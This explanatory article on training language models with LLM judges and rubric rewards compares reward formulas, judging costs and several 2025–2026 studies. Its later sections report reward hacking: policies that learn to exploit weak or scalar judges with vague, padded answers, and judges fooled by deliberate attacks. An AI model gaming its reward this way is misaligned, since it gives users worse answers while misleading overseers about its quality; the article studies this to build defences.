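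The right weights also depend on how the code will be used. According to the guidance, BigCodeArena's voters, who tried out finished programs, cared more about how the programs looked than how the code was organised. The developers choosing completions had to keep the code in their own files, and they seem to have valued clarity more than the judges did. A judge that reads only the request and two programs may not be able to tell how the code will be used. A developer can supply that context by naming the priorities, as the instruction to Themis does. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) adds that verdicts on code also vary with the judge, the task format and the prompt design.

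A fixed menu of criteria is most useful for qualities that users forget to mention. Someone who asks for a login page rarely asks for protection against attackers, so a judge that derives its criteria from the request could leave security out. A permanent entry for security would at least prompt the judge to consider it every time. But some criteria are too specific to a request to be listed in advance. One RubricBench request asked for a query converter that handles "all the cases", and the useful criterion was whether the response admitted that this was impossible.

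## Using the judge to train other models

To train a policy with a generative judge, developers need a rule that converts the judge's written verdicts into a numerical reward for each response.

### From a verdict to a reward

A pointwise judge reads one response and ends its assessment with a score, which serves as the reward. Scoring each response takes one complete run of the judge. But coarse scores often tie, which can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from.

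A judge with a rubric can decide each criterion separately and add up the results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted sum of this kind:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not.

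Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take. The correct dose has a weight of 4, while side effects, storage advice and when to see a doctor have a weight of 2 each. A response with the wrong dose that covers everything else scores 0.6, and one that gives only the correct dose scores 0.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. It describes an alternative that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them.

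BR-RM picks a winner but doesn't score responses, so the natural reward for a response is the share of its comparisons that it wins. That share depends on which comparisons the judge makes.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose the policy writes responses A, B, C and D, and the judge compares every pair in both orders to offset position bias. This takes 12 calls, two for each of the six pairs. A wins every comparison it is in, and D loses every one. When the judge compares B and C, it picks whichever comes first, so each wins one of the two comparisons.

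*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method that picks one response at random as the reference and compares the others only with that one. For $n$ responses, this takes $2(n-1)$ calls instead of $n(n-1)$.

| Response | Reward, all pairs | Reward, B as reference | Reward, D as reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
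| Judge calls | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Using B as the reference gives the same rewards with half as many calls. If the reference is D, the weakest response, the other three tie because each beats D, and the policy learns only to avoid responses like D. A judge that scores both responses in each comparison would lose less information, because A could still beat D by a wider margin than C does.

### What a ten-second judge costs

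The table shows how long one copy of the judge would need for a training step with 128 prompts if it made one comparison at a time. It uses ten seconds per comparison, rounded from BR-RM-8B's 9.5. In the circle method, which NVIDIA uses, the judge compares each response only with the next one, and the last with the first.

| Comparisons | Calls, 4 responses | Hours per step | Calls, 16 responses | Hours per step |
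| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs, both orders | 12 | 4.3 | 240 | 85 |
| One reference, both orders | 6 | 2.1 | 30 | 10.7 |
| Circle | 4 | 1.4 | 16 | 5.7 |

In practice, a server can process many comparisons at once, and a developer can run many copies of the judge. With 64 copies, 4.3 hours falls to about four minutes and 85 hours to about 80 minutes, which is still a long time when training can take hundreds of steps.

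Jiao and colleagues reply that asynchronous training hides the delay, because the policy keeps generating and updating while the judge works on earlier responses. They also argue that reward quality often limits training more than speed does, since a fast but noisy reward can destabilise training.

Their reply addresses the waiting but not the amount of computation. The judge still has to keep up with the policy on average, or the backlog grows. If the delay is long, the policy also learns from responses written by an older version of itself. Jiao and colleagues report BR-RM's accuracy on benchmarks but don't report any policy trained with it, so they have not shown that its extra accuracy justifies the extra computation.

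### What developers disclose

NVIDIA trains its own models with generative judges, but the judges it describes make a single pass. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a judge from Qwen3-235B. The judge reads the conversation and two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and scores each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

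NVIDIA samples 16 responses per prompt and compares each with the next in a circle, so each response appears once first and once second. This takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare all pairs in one order. A response's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. If the two helpfulness scores tie, NVIDIA uses the ranking score $s_r$ to break the tie, adding $3.5 - s_r$ to the first score and subtracting it from the second. For example, if both responses score 4 and the ranking score is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. The tie-break can therefore outweigh a difference in helpfulness, since the second response now scores below one that got a 3 in another comparison.

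During training, the policy's responses quickly got longer, mostly in the private reasoning that the judge never read. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses shorter than others to the same prompt, and a further bonus for the shortest one if its score was in the top fifth. It reports that verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a scalar reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) switched to the same kind of generative judge as Nemotron 3 Nano, but compares all pairs of responses instead of comparing them in a circle. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, critiques its own responses. Chen and colleagues cite this as an example of generative judging for subjective tasks.

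### Checking values with a program

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model at Huawei to answer questions about images. Their method, RLR³, sorts the criteria in each rubric by how a system can check them. Suppose the question is what time a clock shows. For the criterion "states 10:15", a language model extracts the time from the response, and an ordinary program compares it with the right answer. The criterion "explains the position of the hands" has no value to compare, so the language model judges the response and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1.

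The language model that extracts the time does not receive the right answer, because it might copy that answer. It does not receive the image in either role, because it could read the clock itself and credit the response with an answer the response never gave.

RLR³ also divides criteria into essential and additional ones. A response that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, as one with the wrong dose would in the medicine example. A response that only partly meets two essential criteria also gets zero. This rule can be harsh because RLR³ first stretches the scores within each group to make small differences count. By the published formulas, a response that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria can get zero reward if others in its group score higher on both.

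Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with a reward based only on the final answer, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and three training sets. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5% over 15 benchmarks.

| Training set | Final answer only (%) | RLR³ (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are modest. For both methods, Yu and colleagues picked the model version that scored best on the same 15 benchmarks, so all the trained scores are somewhat inflated. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from checking values with a program and how much from having more criteria.

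A test of the judge is more informative about the program. Yu and colleagues built 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds, and measured how often the judge gave them undeserved credit. The table shows the two kinds that received it most often.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses (%) | Undeserved credit, no final answer (%) | Undeserved credit, deliberate attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
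| RLR³ | 95.0 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| Also sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| Also sees the right answers | 94.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| No program check | 95.3 | 15.1 | 21.2 |

The version without a program check has the highest accuracy on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would have ranked it first. A gap of three or four points on 250 responses could be partly due to chance, but the full version gave the least undeserved credit on all four kinds. However, attacks succeeded more often on the criteria with a program check (21.4%) than on those the judge decided on its own (13.7%), presumably because a language model still extracts the value.

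### Training with Skill-RM

Chen and colleagues used Skill-RM, which retrieves criteria and tools as it needs them, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions. The judge checked each response separately and based the reward on the share of the instruction's requirements that the response met. Judging used 16 processors and training the policy used 8, which is a rough indication of how much computation asynchronous training would hide.

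The policy's average score on three instruction-following benchmarks rose from 37.0% to 45.9%. Two publicly released models trained by other methods scored 44.7% and 45.1%, but the judge was not the only difference in their training.

A second experiment is a fairer test because it changed only the reward. The judge compared each new response with one fixed response from the untrained policy, so each reward took one call to the judge. A win earned 1, a loss 0 and a failed judgment 0.5.

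| Reward | Trained policy, average (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B with a plain prompt | 40.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Python | 43.1 |
| Skill-RM with checklists | 44.8 |
| Skill-RM with checklists, checking code in the prompt | 45.6 |
| Skill-RM with checklists, checking code loaded on demand | 44.4 |

Giving the judge access to Python improved the policy by 2.4 points, although it had slightly lowered the judge's average on the judging benchmarks. Loading material on demand, the idea behind Skill-RM, did worse here than putting the checking code directly in the prompt. Once the policy beats a fixed reference almost every time, nearly every response earns a reward of 1 and the policy has little left to learn from, but these results don't test that limit.

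### The best judge and the weakest policy

In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write both responses and rubrics. A fixed 1.7-billion-parameter model scores the responses using the rubrics. The larger model alternates between 50 steps of learning to answer and 50 steps of learning to write rubrics. A rubric's reward increases with the margin by which a recent response outscores one from earlier in training, on the assumption that the later response is better.

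The rubrics became more concrete with training. One required "the correct maximum area of 144", so the small judge only had to look for a number instead of following a proof. The share of criteria that contained an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

Li and colleagues then compared policies trained with different rewards. The policy score is an average over 12 benchmarks of maths, code, reasoning, knowledge and writing.

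| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 (%) | Trained policy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 86.4 | 59.7 |
| Rubric-ARM | 56.1 | 67.5 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1, prompted | 36.6 | 66.7 |
| Rubrics from Qwen3-8B, prompted | 26.2 | 67.5 |

The scalar model was by far the most accurate judge, but the policy trained with it was the worst by seven points. More than half of that policy's gap to EvoLM's comes from two benchmarks, one of code and one of logic puzzles, while the two policies were almost equal on maths. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy trained with the scalar model learned to exploit that model's fixed preferences.

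The table doesn't include the policy's score before training, so it can't show how much each reward improved the policy. With rubrics from Qwen3-8B, the small judge could barely tell good responses from bad, scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing on RewardBench 2. The policy trained with those rubrics still scored 67.5%. Perhaps most of the rewards barely changed the policy's score, and the scalar model lowered it. If so, the result is evidence against training with the scalar model, but only weak evidence that EvoLM's rubrics improve a policy much.

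EvoLM's own lead is also uncertain. According to the paper's text, the standard version makes training pairs in three ways, but the table of variants lists 69.3% for one of them alone and 67.8% for all three together. Benchmark accuracy is sometimes a good guide, though. In the earlier experiment on rewarding good reasons, the more accurate judge also produced the better chat model.

### Passing the rubric without improving

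An error that is rare in a judge's test set can become common during training. If the judge accepts a vague remark about drug interactions as a specific warning, the policy can learn to make vague remarks in most of its responses.

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured this with policies that answered medical and science questions. They used two training judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76 to 83% of criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92%. Every 25 steps, they calculated the weighted share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

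| Training judge | Medical (%) | Science (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | From 39 to 65 | From 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off, so most of the medical policy's apparent gains late in training were not real. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit for meeting part of a requirement, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted statements that were on topic but missed the specific point.

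A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse responses if the rubric leaves something out. With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

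The rubrics probably caused much of this, because 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence is a correlation, though, and the panel's overall preferences may have their own biases.

BR-RM chooses criteria separately for each pair of responses, so a policy trained with it would not be scored on one fixed list. But the criteria it can choose from include one for completeness and none for conciseness or relevance, the two qualities that fell most in this experiment. The Communication Clarity criterion might cover them if the judge interprets it broadly.

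### Defences

The best-tested defence is a stronger judge. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B cut the number of wrongly credited criteria to about a seventh. It also reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require a panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and they measure how probable it finds those responses with and without the rubric:

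$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the rubric and $y$ is a response, with log-probabilities averaged per token. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. $\Delta$ moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's reward was still rising near the end of training. Stopping when $\Delta$ peaks would avoid the worst exploitation of a weak judge, but $\Delta$ can't be used to find what the rubric omits, because it measures progress towards that rubric.

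Other proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising for the same list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria and their weights during training in response to the policy's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.
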